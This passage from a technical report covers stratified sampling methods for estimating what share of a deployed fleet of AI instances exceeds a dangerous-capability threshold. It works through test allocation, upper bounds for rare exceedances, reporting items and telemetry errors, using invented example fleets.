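The evidence for limited budgets therefore comes from simulation. Morikawa and colleagues built an artificial population of 100,000 units in five strata. The largest stratum had 50,000 units and an error rate of 2%, and the smallest had 1,000 units and an error rate of 35%. They also used CivilComments, a collection of real online comments, which they divided into fifths by how confident a fixed text classifier was in its labels. The share of comments the classifier mislabeled ranged from 31.2% in the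 least confident fifth to 2.1% in the most confident.

The table gives each method's mean squared error divided by that of Neyman allocation with the true variances, for budgets from 100 to 2,000 tests. H-CLIP-OGD adjusts the allocation gradually and always gives each stratum a minimum chance of selection.

| Method | Artificial population | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
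| H-CLIP-OGD | 1.17–1.32 | 0.97–1.11 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Two-stage plug-in | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Greedy plug-in | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

TS-Neyman stayed within about 15% of the ideal error. The ratios below 1 are presumably noise, since the CivilComments figures come from only 500 simulated samples per budget. Both plug-in rules did worse than giving every stratum the same number of tests. On CivilComments, their disadvantage grew with the budget. Two-stage plug-in had 1.3 times the ideal error with 100 labels and 15.7 times with 2,000, probably because extra labels reduce the ideal error but do not go to a stratum the rule has undersampled. With 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the least confident fifth, TS-Neyman gave 695 and greedy plug-in gave 1,506.

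TS-Neyman had a modest advantage of 7–14% over equal allocation on CivilComments. Its main benefit is avoiding very poor allocations, which smoothing and floors also do. Neither population had a stratum with a rate as low as A's, which is a tenth of the lowest rate tested.

### Slow tests and batches

TS-Neyman needs each result before it can choose the next test. Checking a classifier's label can be immediate, but a full capability test may take hours or days. If each took a day, 1,000 tests run one after another would take nearly three years, during which the instances would keep changing. Running them 100 at a time would take ten days.

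A developer could adapt the algorithm for batches by repeating steps 3 to 5 a hundred times without waiting for results, counting each planned test in n_h, and then running the whole batch. Morikawa and colleagues did not test this, and they list batches and delayed results among the conditions that could disrupt early allocations.

Two batches may be enough, without continuous updating, if the developer smooths the pilot results well. Shen and colleagues compared their method, which has one pilot and one main round, with a version of TS-Neyman adapted to 0/1 outcomes. Their method had a lower average error at all four budgets, even though they tuned TS-Neyman with hindsight. They sampled repeated runs of the same tasks, whereas a fleet developer samples different instances, so the ranking might not carry over.

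Waiting for a pilot to finish also slows the evaluation, which in Shen and colleagues' experiments took 34% longer with 8 runs per task and 11% longer with 64. Starting early on the follow-up runs most likely to be needed reduced these delays to 11% and 7%. A fleet developer could do the same by starting main-round tests in stratum A during the pilot, since any sensible allocation puts several hundred tests there. The developer should draw the order of instances in advance and keep to it, because counting whichever tests finish first would favor instances that are quick to test, and speed could be related to capability.

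There is no settled rule for the size of the pilot. For experiments with a treatment and a control group, Yamin recommends about n^(2/3) observations, or 100 out of 1,000. Shen and colleagues' method spends half the budget on the pilot when there are 8 runs per task and a quarter when there are 64. A pilot of 100 tests spread over five strata gives each stratum 20, and 96% of such pilots would find no exceedances in A. A pilot of this size could still separate D and E from the rest, which is enough to improve the allocation if the developer smooths the low rates.

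### When proportional allocation is safer

Proportional allocation needs no rates, so a misleading pilot cannot harm it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* adds a formal argument based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a large error without any assumption about the rates:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε² / Σ(W_h² / n_h))

Proportional allocation minimizes the sum and so gives the strongest guarantee of this type. But the guarantee is too weak to be useful when exceedance is rare. With 1,000 tests and a true share of 1.49%, it ensures only that the error will be below 4.3 percentage points with 95% probability.

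The study's experiment estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on 8,000 academic questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true rates. Equal allocation did badly because a few confidence levels contained most of the answers. Knowing the true rates would have reduced the variance by only 4% compared with proportional allocation, so even a small pilot to estimate them could have used more labels than it saved.

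A developer can make the same comparison before deciding whether to run a pilot. If the pilot uses 10% of the tests and its results do not count toward the estimate, the variance rises by 11%, so Neyman allocation must reduce the variance by more than 10% to be worthwhile. In the invented fleet, it reduces the variance by 49% compared with proportional allocation. The reduction might be far smaller in a real fleet, and a developer testing one for the first time would not know how large it is. Allocating half the tests proportionally and half by smoothed rates limits the loss if the reduction is small, and the results provide better rates for the next round.

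## Allocating tests for several purposes at once

Neyman allocation is the best way to divide tests when the only goal is to estimate the share of the whole fleet that exceeds the threshold. A developer may also want to know whether any instance exceeds it, what the rate is in each domain, how many users are affected, or how common a second dangerous capability is. These questions call for different allocations. Gentle (1996) warned that when a survey has several purposes, an allocation that is efficient for some estimates may be inefficient for others.

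### Finding a single exceedance

The chance that the tests find at least one exceedance is

1 − Π (1 − p_h)^(n_h)

Each test in stratum h multiplies the chance of finding nothing by 1 − p_h. To minimize that chance, every test should go to the stratum with the highest rate, whatever its size. In the invented fleet, ten tests in stratum E have a 99.4% chance of finding something, compared with 80% for ten tests in D and 14% for ten drawn from the whole fleet. Simple random sampling would need about 340 tests to match the ten in E. But ten tests are too few to estimate even E's rate precisely, and they give no information about the other 99% of the fleet.

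This approach depends on knowing which stratum is riskiest. Suppose one of two strata has a rate of 40% and the other a rate of zero, and the developer can't tell which is which. Putting all ten tests in one stratum succeeds half the time, while putting five in each succeeds 92% of the time.

Proportional allocation is a reasonable choice when there are many candidate strata and the rates are unknown. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies comparisons of models by human judges, proves that if a difference could lie in any of many types of prompt, no allocation does much better in the worst case than a proportional one. A developer checking whether an update has changed the fleet at all faces a similar problem, though the theorem is about preferences, not exceedance.

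### A separate figure for each group

A regulator or a large customer may want an exceedance rate for each domain or tenant class. One possible goal is to make the least precise of these rates as precise as possible. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) has a similar goal for scoring model answers, minimizing the largest error instead of the average. In a fleet, equal standard errors in all strata require tests roughly in proportion to S_h², regardless of stratum size. Of 1,000 tests, A would get 7 and E 441. The standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points in every stratum, too large to be useful for A, whose rate is 0.2%. The standard error of the fleet-wide share, 1.49%, would be about 1.2 points.

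A relative target has the opposite problem. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the rate in every stratum would take more than 7,000 tests in A but only about 24 in E.

A minimum number of tests per group avoids both extremes, and the developer can base it on what the tests should detect. If a share r of a group exceeds, the number of tests with a 95% chance of finding at least one exceedance is

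m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

This gives 59 tests for a rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%.

### Quotas, power allocation and mixtures

To combine a minimum with Neyman allocation, the developer sets

n_h = max(m, λN_h S_h)

and chooses λ so that the tests add up to n. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a similar rule, with a minimum sample per stratum and also a lower limit on the estimated variance, which guards against a false zero from a pilot.

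Power allocation, which Michael Bankier proposed in 1988, reduces the influence of size gradually. As Hidiroglou presents it, the rule is

n_h ∝ X_h^q × S_h / Ȳ_h

where X_h measures the size or importance of stratum h, Ȳ_h is the average outcome there, and q lies between 0 and 1. If X_h is the stratum's total for the outcome, q = 1 gives Neyman allocation. At q = 0 size has no effect, and every stratum gets the same sample if S_h/Ȳ_h is similar throughout. Bankier recommended 0.3 or 0.5. In simulated retail data, Hidiroglou preferred 0.1 to 0.3, and Hidiroglou found that values of 0.5 and above hurt precision most in the smaller provinces.

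The original formula does not suit rare exceedance. S_h/Ȳ_h becomes √((1 − p_h)/p_h), which is 22 in stratum A and 1.2 in E, so lowering q moves tests toward the safest stratum. With q = 0.5 and X_h as the number of instances that exceed, E gets 44 tests, fewer than the 61 under Neyman allocation. A rule that was meant to protect small groups would harm the one that most needs testing. The developer can instead use

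n_h ∝ N_h^q × S_h

which is a special case of a more general formula that Hidiroglou also gives.

A third compromise mixes proportional and Neyman allocation:

n_h = αnN_h/N + (1 − α)n_h*

where n_h* is the Neyman allocation and α is the weight on the proportional part. The table compares the compromises for 1,000 tests of the invented fleet.

| Rule | Tests in A | Tests in E | Increase in fleet variance | Standard error of E's rate (percentage points) |
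|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 392 | 61 | 0% | 6.1 |
| At least 100 per stratum | 375 | 100 | 2% | 4.6 |
| At least 150 per stratum | 336 | 150 | 7% | 3.7 |
| 200 per stratum | 200 | 200 | 32% | 3.1 |
| Power, N_h^0.8 × S_h | 285 | 104 | 8% | 4.5 |
| Half proportional, half Neyman | 546 | 36 | 12% | 8.0 |

Testing 200 instances in every stratum raises the standard error for the fleet from 0.25 to 0.29 percentage points and halves the standard error for E. Most of the extra fleet error comes from A, which loses almost half its tests. A minimum of 150 achieves most of the improvement in E with a much smaller increase in the fleet's standard error.

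Small departures from Neyman allocation are cheap because the relative increase in variance is

(1/n) Σ (n_h − n_h*)² / n_h

The differences are squared, so a small one reduces precision very little. When only one stratum has too few tests, a quota loses less precision than power allocation. The quota moves only the tests needed to bring E up to the minimum, while power allocation also moves tests into C and D.

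The half-and-half mixture gives E fewer tests than Neyman allocation does, but it has an advantage for questions the developer did not plan for. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* (Rebecq and Merly-Alpa, 2018) showed this with 102,172 French industrial firms. It divided a sample of 1,000 among 88 strata to estimate total turnover, and used the number of firms in the Paris region as an unrelated second quantity. Neyman allocation reduced the standard error for turnover from €24.7 billion under proportional allocation to €9.8 billion, but raised the error for the Paris count by two thirds. The half-and-half mixture, which is common in surveys by the French statistics institute, had an error of €11.4 billion for turnover and raised the error for the Paris count by only 15%.

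They also proposed choosing α by moving from proportional toward Neyman allocation until the variance stops falling quickly, which gave α = 0.64 for these firms. Bankier's rule with q = 0.25 was better than the mixture for turnover within the transport-equipment industry, but it doubled the error for location. A developer that wants more detail on the capability it planned for should therefore use quotas or a power rule, while one that expects to reuse the sample for other capabilities should mix in some proportional allocation.

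### Counting users or harm

The fleet share counts every instance once, even if one adapter serves 20 employees and another serves one person. Let u_h be the number of users per instance in stratum h. The share of users whose instance exceeds the threshold is then

Σ N_h u_h p_h / Σ N_h u_h

and the best allocation becomes

n_h ∝ N_h u_h S_h

Suppose each instance in stratum E has 20 users, each in D has 3, and every other instance has one. The fleet then has 125,000 users, 8.0% of whom use an instance above the threshold, although only 1.49% of instances are above it. Allocating tests to estimate the share of users raises the number in E from 61 to 504 and lowers the number in A from 392 to 161. The same tests can still estimate the share of instances, but with about twice the variance of Neyman allocation.

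If user numbers vary within a stratum and are unrelated to exceedance there, S_h² must include that variation. The product u_h S_h is then replaced by the square root of

ū_h² p_h(1 − p_h) + p_h σ_h²

where ū_h and σ_h² are the mean and variance of users per instance. This restores the case for a take-all stratum, which was weak when every instance counted equally. An adapter with 50,000 users can affect the result as much as thousands of personal instances, so the developer should probably test it with certainty.

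To weight by harm, the developer replaces u_h with a measure of how much damage an instance above the threshold could do, for example because it has access to laboratory equipment. These weights strongly affect the allocation, since doubling a stratum's harm weight doubles its value in the formula, while doubling a low exceedance rate raises that value by only about 41%. Harm weights also depend on judgment, so the developer should fix them before testing and publish the unweighted share alongside the weighted one.

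### Two capabilities with different risky strata

A developer may want to test for both cyber and biology skills. One allocation can serve both tests if the same strata are mixed for both skills. *Integer programming formulations applied to optimal allocation in stratified sampling* makes this point about positively correlated survey variables. The allocations conflict when the risky strata differ, as in a second invented fleet of 100,000 instances. The last three columns show allocations of 1,000 instances, each of which takes both tests.

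| Stratum | Instances | Cyber rate | Biology rate | Best for cyber | Best for biology | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 590 | 633 | 572 |
| Software | 6,000 | 20% | 1% | 352 | 94 | 249 |
| Life science | 4,000 | 1% | 25% | 58 | 273 | 179 |

Using the best allocation for biology raises the variance of the cyber estimate by 88%, and using the best one for cyber raises the variance of the biology estimate by 98%. The compromise minimizes the sum of the two variances:

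n_h ∝ N_h √(S²_cyber,h + S²_bio,h)

It raises the variance by 12% for cyber and 15% for biology, compared with the best allocation for each.

The developer may instead have a precision target for each capability and want the smallest sample that meets them all. This is a standard problem in official statistics. In general, it is to minimize the total number of tests subject to

Σ W_h² S_hk² / n_h ≤ v_k for every capability k

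where S_hk is the standard deviation for capability k in stratum h and v_k is the largest acceptable variance. Bethel (1989), in *Sample allocation in multivariate surveys*, expressed the solution through Lagrange multipliers, which are weights λ_k on the targets. When all tests cost the same,

n_h ∝ N_h √(Σ λ_k S_hk²)

A target that the sample meets with room to spare gets a weight of zero.

Suppose the target is a standard error of 0.22 percentage points for each capability. Testing cyber alone would require 963 instances, and testing biology alone would require 835. Taking the larger of the two allocations in each stratum gives 1,134 instances. The joint solution requires only 1,031, with 587 general, 291 software and 153 life-science instances.

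But the joint solution is not always cheaper for a developer. An extra question adds little to the cost of a household survey, while a second capability test may cost as much as the first. A developer who prepares the 1,134 instances can run the cyber test on only the 963 it needs and the biology test on only the 835, if it selects each set at random within each stratum. This takes 1,798 tests, whereas the joint solution takes 2,062 because it includes both tests for all 1,031 instances. The joint solution is therefore cheaper only if preparing an instance costs more than about 2.6 times as much as running one test.

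Bethel's weights also show which precision target adds most to the sample size. In this example they are 0.67 for cyber and 0.33 for biology. By Bethel's result, each 1% cut in the acceptable standard error increases the sample size by a percentage equal to twice the weight. A 1% tighter target needs about 14 more instances for cyber and 7 for biology, so relaxing the cyber target removes twice as many instances as relaxing the biology target by the same percentage. *Sensitivity Analysis for Multivariate Optimal Sample Allocation* (2026) reverses the problem by fixing the total sample, at 241 in its example, and looking for the best precision across all variables, which is closer to the position of a developer with a fixed number of tests.

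### Targets for many groups

The same method can handle a target for every domain as well as for the fleet. Taking the larger of several Neyman allocations can then miss the domain targets, because each allocation is optimized only for the total. *More with Less* (Tam, 2026) demonstrated this on a simulated population of a million people in 100 strata and 10 regions. The targets were a coefficient of variation of 3% nationally and 8% in each region, for employment, unemployment and hours worked. Unemployment, the rarest outcome at about 4%, required 68,697 people to meet the national target, compared with 768 for employment. With that larger sample, the coefficient for unemployment was still 13.5% in the worst region. Bethel's method met every target with 91,308 people.

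Tam then reduced the sample to 18,262 by fitting a statistical model that lets each region's estimate draw on data from the others. In one sample, the model's estimates of unemployment rates were off by 13% on average across regions, and by much more in a region that was unlike the rest. Such large errors for unusual groups are a serious drawback in capability testing, where an unusual domain may be the one the developer most needs to find.

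The calculation is routine for a computer. James Chromy's 1987 algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the allocation meets every target within a chosen tolerance. Glassbrenner notes in *Designing Samples to Satisfy Many Variance Constraints* that it may fail to converge and does not generally give the exact answer. Glassbrenner's alternative is exact but requires nested groups, where smaller groups combine into larger ones without overlapping. The US Monthly Retail Trade Survey has this structure, with about 800 strata and about 100 targets. Targets for domains and for the whole fleet are also nested, but adding targets for tenant classes that cut across domains breaks the nesting. The R function documented in *Multivariate optimal allocation* applies Bethel's method with a target for each domain and a default minimum of two units per stratum.

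### The objection that an average neglects small groups

Morikawa and colleagues developed TS-Neyman to estimate an average precisely, but they caution that an allocation that minimizes the error of one average may give few tests to groups that are small or have low variance, even if those groups matter for safety or fairness.

Suppose the original invented fleet also has a stratum of 500 instances used in hospitals, and the developer expects 1% of them to exceed. Neyman allocation gives this stratum 6 of 1,000 tests. If the true rate is 20%, there is a 26% chance that none of the 6 exceeds. That result would barely affect the fleet estimate, because the 100 dangerous instances are only 0.1% of the fleet, but it would falsely reassure the hospitals.

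Morikawa and colleagues recommend setting minimum quotas, publishing the number of tests in each stratum along with the uncertainty, and choosing the subgroup measures in advance. In this example, a quota of 59 tests for the hospitals raises the variance of the fleet estimate by about 5%. Publishing the counts lets a hospital see whether a result of zero comes from 6 tests or 59. Choosing the groups in advance stops the developer from reporting only those with reassuring results.

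Quotas resolve the objection only when there are few groups. Twenty groups with 59 tests each would need 1,180 tests, more than the whole budget. The developer would then have to combine groups, accept weaker detection or pay for more tests. Quotas also protect only listed groups, so a small, risky group that nobody has identified within stratum A would still get very few tests.

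## Estimating the fleet's exceedance share and its uncertainty

Under Neyman allocation, 1,000 tests of the invented fleet should find about 56 exceedances. The sample's exceedance share is then 5.6%, nearly four times the fleet's true share of 1.49%, because the developer tested the risky strata more heavily. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance, as would happen here if the developer reported the sample's share as the fleet's.

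### Weighting the results

To estimate the fleet's exceedance share, the developer adds up the sampling weights, N_h/n_h, of all the exceedances and divides by the size of the fleet. The table applies this to a set of invented results.

| Stratum | Instances | Tests | Exceedances found | Weight | Estimated instances that exceed | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70,000 | 392 | 0 | 178.6 | 0 | 0 |
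| B | 20,000 | 249 | 3 | 80.3 | 241 | 18,959 |
| C | 6,000 | 164 | 8 | 36.6 | 293 | 9,968 |
| D | 3,000 | 134 | 20 | 22.4 | 448 | 8,209 |
| E | 1,000 | 61 | 25 | 16.4 | 410 | 3,785 |
| Whole fleet | 100,000 | 1,000 | 56 | | 1,391 | 40,921 |

The last column is

N_h² (1 − n_h/N_h) × p̂_h(1 − p̂_h) / (n_h − 1)

where p̂_h is the share of the stratum's tests that exceeded. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits AI benchmarks, uses an equivalent formula. The estimate is 1,391 instances, or 1.39% of the fleet (the strata add up to 1,392 because of rounding). The standard error is √40,921, or 202 instances. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 995 to 1,788 instances, or about 1.0% to 1.8%.

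This interval happens to contain the true share, but it is too narrow because it uses a standard error of 0.20 percentage points, while the design's true standard error is 0.25.

### A stratum with no exceedances

The difference comes from stratum A. It accounts for 39% of the variance under the true rates, but the formula gives it a variance of zero when none of its tests shows an exceedance, which happens in about 46% of samples. If one of its 392 tests had shown an exceedance, the estimate would have risen to 1,570 instances and the standard error to 270.

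Finding no exceedances in 392 tests is compatible with quite a high rate. The upper 95% bound is the rate p at which the chance of finding none, (1 − p)³⁹², falls to 5%. This rate is 0.76%, or about 533 instances, more than a third of the true total for the fleet. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of tests, gives 0.77%, or 536 instances. The developer would need about 2,100 tests in A with no exceedances to bring this bound below 100 instances.

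The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples are roughly normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations of a single benchmark with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They also note that the interval has zero width when a model gets every question right or every one wrong. Stratum A still has this problem with nearly 400 tests, because the normal approximation depends on the number of exceedances as well as the number of tests.

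The approximation would still fail if A had one exceedance. The usual interval for A's rate would run from −0.25% to 0.76%, although a rate cannot be negative. Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001) note the same problem in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*. The upper end would also be too low, since an exact 95% interval would extend to 1.4%.

In the invented fleet, the nominal 95% interval for the overall share contains the true share in about 92% of samples, but in only about 84% of those where A shows no exceedance. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true share lie entirely below it, making the fleet look safer than it is. Coverage can be worse elsewhere. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) cites simulations in which nominal 95% intervals had less than 85% coverage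 when under 2% of people had the disease.

Switching to Student's t-distribution, as textbooks often suggest for stratified samples, does not solve the problem. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) give an example from their work on election audits in *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean*. Two equal strata each contain 99% of values just above 0.505 and 1% at zero, so the true average is 0.5. With 50 draws from each stratum, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no zeros. The estimated variance is then zero because all the sampled values are identical, and the t-test wrongly indicates that the average is above 0.5.

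### Adding separate upper bounds

For a safety decision, the most useful figure is often an upper bound on the fleet's exceedance share. The simplest valid method, which Wright suggested in 1991, is to calculate an exact upper bound for each stratum and add them up. For all five bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/5), or 98.98%. For the results above, the bounds are about 814, 793, 618, 705 and 566 instances, which add up to about 3,500, or 3.5% of the fleet.

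*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai, 2023) finds that the exact interval for a single rare-event rate is conservative but always reaches its stated confidence level. Adding several such bounds gives a much looser result because, as Spertus and colleagues explain, the method bounds every stratum's rate separately when the developer only needs to bound their weighted sum. The total would be 3,500 only if the tests had been misleadingly favorable in all five strata at once.

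One advantage of separate bounds is that the developer can reuse them. If they all hold simultaneously, they also give a valid bound on the share of users affected, or on any harm-weighted share, without further correction. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) proves this for a set of possible weightings.

### Exact and conservative methods for the total

Wendell and Schmee (1996) find an upper bound by testing possible totals for the number of exceedances in the fleet. For each total, they consider every way of distributing the exceedances among the strata and calculate the chance of an estimate as low as the one observed. They reject the total if that chance is below 5% for every distribution. The upper bound is the largest total they don't reject.

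The number of ways to distribute exceedances among strata grows very quickly. According to *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 300 exceedances and ten strata of 400 units. In *Exact and Conservative Inference for the Average Treatment Effect in Stratified Experiments*, Li, Spertus and Stark (2025) consider the method impractical beyond about three strata, which rules it out for the invented fleet.

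Philip Stark's alternative stays fast with many strata. For each stratum, it calculates the chance of finding as few exceedances as the tests did if the stratum contained a given hypothetical number of exceedances. It then combines these chances using Ronald Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms. The worst distribution is easy to find because the algorithm can add hypothetical exceedances one at a time, each in the stratum where it reduces the combined chance least.

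For the invented results, this gives an upper bound of about 2,670 instances, or 2.7%. Almost half of that bound comes from stratum A, where each test represents the most instances and exceedances are easiest to miss.

*Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* compares the three methods on strata of 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 units, with 50 draws from each. There was one case in the draws from each of the first two strata and none in those from the third, so the estimate is 100 cases. The upper bounds were 643 from adding separate bounds, 499 from Fisher's rule and 298 from Wendell and Schmee's method. But Fisher's rule can give the lowest bound when the strata differ greatly. With three strata of 100 units, 25 draws from each, and 20, 0 and 0 cases found, it gave a bound of 102, compared with 105 from Wendell and Schmee's method and 118 from adding separate bounds.

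Fisher's rule is still conservative. In a simulation with a nominal confidence level of 95%, its upper bound was at or above the true total in 999 of 1,000 samples.

### Approximate and Bayesian bounds

Survey statisticians also use approximations that take less computation. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* modifies the exact binomial interval for survey data. The version that Bayer and colleagues tested replaces the number of tests with an effective sample size calculated from the estimated variance. This does not help when A has no observed exceedances. The estimated variance also leaves A out, so the formula gives an effective sample size of about 2,900 for 1,000 tests and an upper bound of only 1.8%.

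Bayer and colleagues recommend a gamma interval instead, which treats the weighted estimate as a sum of rare-event counts. For the upper limit, it adds one imaginary exceedance with the largest weight in the sample, here A's, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.1%. In their simulations with accurate tests, the gamma interval's coverage was at least the stated confidence level in every setting, while coverage of the competing methods fell below 60% in the worst cases. However, the gamma intervals were often two or three times as wide when the weights varied a lot.

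A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before testing. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After x exceedances in n tests, the updated distribution is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). To apply this to a stratified fleet, the developer can draw a random rate from each stratum's distribution, weight the rates by stratum size, add them up, and repeat this thousands of times. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of the totals. For the invented results, it is 2.2% with the uniform prior and 2.0% with a prior that adds half an exceedance to each stratum instead of one.

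Bayesian intervals performed well in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, but the true scores were mostly far from zero, so the results provide little evidence of how well the intervals work at a rate of 0.2%.

| Method | 95% upper bound for the invented results | Support for the confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.7% | Fails when exceedances are rare |
| Binomial with effective sample size | 1.8% | Fails in some simulations with unequal weights |
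| Bayesian, half an exceedance added | 2.0% | Depends on the prior |
| Gamma | 2.1% | Held in all simulations, without a general proof |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.2% | Depends on the prior |
| Fisher's rule | 2.7% | Proved |
| Separate bounds added together | 3.5% | Proved |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 6.0% | Proved |

The methods differ much more when there are many strata. Suppose the developer keeps 54 equal cells, runs 18 tests in each and finds no exceedances. Adding the cells' separate bounds gives an upper bound of 32% of the fleet, and Fisher's rule gives 6.6%. The gamma method gives 0.31%, as does Wendell and Schmee's, which is easy to calculate in this special case. The uniform prior performs badly here because a prior that has little effect in one stratum can dominate the total when it is applied 54 times. It implies an average rate of 5% in every cell, and the 95% interval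 for the fleet runs from about 3.8% to 6.3%, even though none of the 972 tests found an exceedance.

For about five strata, the gamma bound is probably the best main figure to report, with the bound from Fisher's rule beside it for readers who want a guarantee. *CleanScore* similarly always reports a conservative interval next to the large-sample one.

These calculations assume accurate tests and independent draws within each stratum. Imperfect tests widen the interval. In a COVID-19 antibody survey that Bayer and colleagues reanalyzed, allowing for test error widened the interval from 3.0–7.4% to 2.6–7.5%. Shared adapters also widen it if the developer draws whole groups of users instead of single instances, because instances that share an adapter tend to exceed the threshold together.

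### What a report should contain

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for evaluations of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. A developer following it reports the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. The developer also reports what results would prove the conclusions wrong, and whether it registered those conditions in advance. The standard covers tests of a model, not a sample from a fleet, so a fleet report needs further items.

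| Item | What the developer should state | Why an assessor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Its date, the number of instances, and any kinds left out | The estimate covers only the instances on the list |
| Strata | Definitions, sizes, and the date of the usage records | Wrong sizes give wrong weights |
| Sample | How the developer drew it, with tests and weight for each stratum | One exceedance with a large weight, perhaps from a misplaced instance, can dominate the estimate |
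| Test conditions | Threshold, base-model version, memory or adapter snapshot, safeguards, and runs per instance | A refusal may count as a lack of skill |
| Results | Exceedances in each stratum, including zeros | The assessor can recalculate the estimate and try other bounds |
| Failed tests | Number and cause in each stratum, and how the developer counted them | Failures may be related to capability |
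| Uncertainty | The method, its confidence level and the resulting bound | Methods give very different figures |
| Advance rules | A dated copy of the analysis plan, and any departures from it | The developer could otherwise choose rules that suit the results |

Even a few failed tests can matter in a heavily weighted stratum. Suppose 20 of the 392 tests in A can't be completed because they crash or the users delete their accounts first. Leaving out these 20 raises the weight of the other 372 from 179 to 188, which is reasonable if the missing instances resemble the rest. But if all 20 would have exceeded, they would add about 3,600 instances and raise the estimate from 1.4% to 5.0%. An assessor can calculate this worst case only if the report gives failures by stratum. Replacing failed instances with easier ones would hide the failures.

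The developer should also choose the method for calculating the upper bound before testing. For example, its policy might require new safeguards if the bound exceeds 2%. The invented results give a bound of 1.7% with the normal approximation and 2.1% with the gamma method, so a developer who chose the method afterwards could decide whether new safeguards were required. The developer should also fix the number of tests in advance, because stopping as soon as a bound looks favorable invalidates ordinary intervals. Spertus and colleagues designed their sequential tests to remain valid however often the tester checks the results.

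Publishing every detail could reveal to attackers which kinds of instances to target, or identify a customer in a small stratum. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details in full to an independent third party, such as an AI safety institute, and including a statement from that party in the public report.

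## When usage telemetry puts instances in the wrong stratum

A developer assigns each instance to a stratum using telemetry, the usage and account records that a service collects automatically. If a record is wrong, the instance lands in a stratum whose other members are unlike it. Survey statisticians call such a unit a stratum jumper. The typical case is a firm that the sampling frame lists as small but that has since grown large.

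Favre Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont write that a rate of 5–10% stratum jumpers is not unusual in business surveys, usually because of errors in the frame such as outdated entries. For clinical trials, which sort patients into strata before assigning treatments, Thomas (2023) reports in *A note on stratification errors in the analysis of clinical trials* that the rate is typically 1–2%, though it reached 10% in a large trial with complex strata. A search found no published error rate for the usage records of an AI service, so a developer would have to measure its own.

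### How the records go wrong

| Fault | What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost events | An app crashes or goes offline before it reports its usage | A heavily used instance looks light |
| Shared account | Several people use one instance | The domain label fits none of them well, and the user count is too low |
| Duplicate record | The list has an old and a new identifier for the same instance | The instance has about twice the intended chance of selection |
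| Automated traffic | A script sends thousands of near-identical requests | An instance with little in its memory looks heavily used |
| No-retention contract | The developer may not store prompts or answers | The domain is unknown, though billing may still show token counts |
| Misclassified domain | A classifier labels security work as general office work | A technical instance enters a general stratum |
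| Outdated tenant size | The record shows the number of seats at signing | A tenant that has grown stays in the small class |
| Deliberate splitting | A user spreads work over many accounts to stay below a boundary | Each instance looks light but may be riskier than other light ones |
| Drift | The user takes up different work after the frame date | A correct label becomes wrong |

Systematic losses do more damage than random ones. If every app loses about 5% of its events, few instances change places in the ranking, but if one version of the app stops reporting, all its users seem inactive and move into the light-use stratum.

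When a user deliberately splits work across accounts, the usage record may be accurate, because someone who spreads security work over ten accounts does use each one lightly. But if those instances exceed the threshold more often than ordinary light-use ones, they affect the estimate just as falsely labeled instances do.

Changes in usage after the date of the sampling frame matter only if the developer tests live instances. If it freezes a copy of each sampled instance on that date, later use doesn't affect the test. If it tests the live instance a month later, the result reflects a month of use that the stratum label doesn't take into account.

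### What wrong labels do to the estimate

Suppose that 700 of the 70,000 instances in stratum A of the invented fleet are really in heavy technical use at large tenants, and that 40% of them exceed the threshold, as in stratum E. These 700 instances put 280 above the threshold in A, and the other 69,300 add about 139. The fleet then has 1,769 instances above the threshold, a true share of 1.77%.

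The developer doesn't know this and allocates 392 tests to A as planned. On average, the tests find 1.57 of the misplaced exceedances, each with a weight of 179, which adds about 280 to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased because the weight reflects the instance's chance of selection, which depended on the recorded stratum, whether or not the record was right.

However, the estimate is less precise because the exceedance rate in A is 0.6% instead of 0.2%, which roughly triples A's contribution to the variance. The variance of the fleet estimate is about 1.8 times the planned value, and the standard error rises from 0.25 to 0.33 percentage points.

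In about one sample in five, the tests in A find none of the misplaced exceedances. The estimate then averages 1.49%, as if the 700 instances did not exist, and the calculated standard error does not reflect this omission. In another fifth of samples, the tests find three or more, which count as at least 536 instances instead of 280. Proven upper bounds, such as the one from Fisher's rule, remain valid in all these cases because they don't assume that the instances in a stratum are alike.

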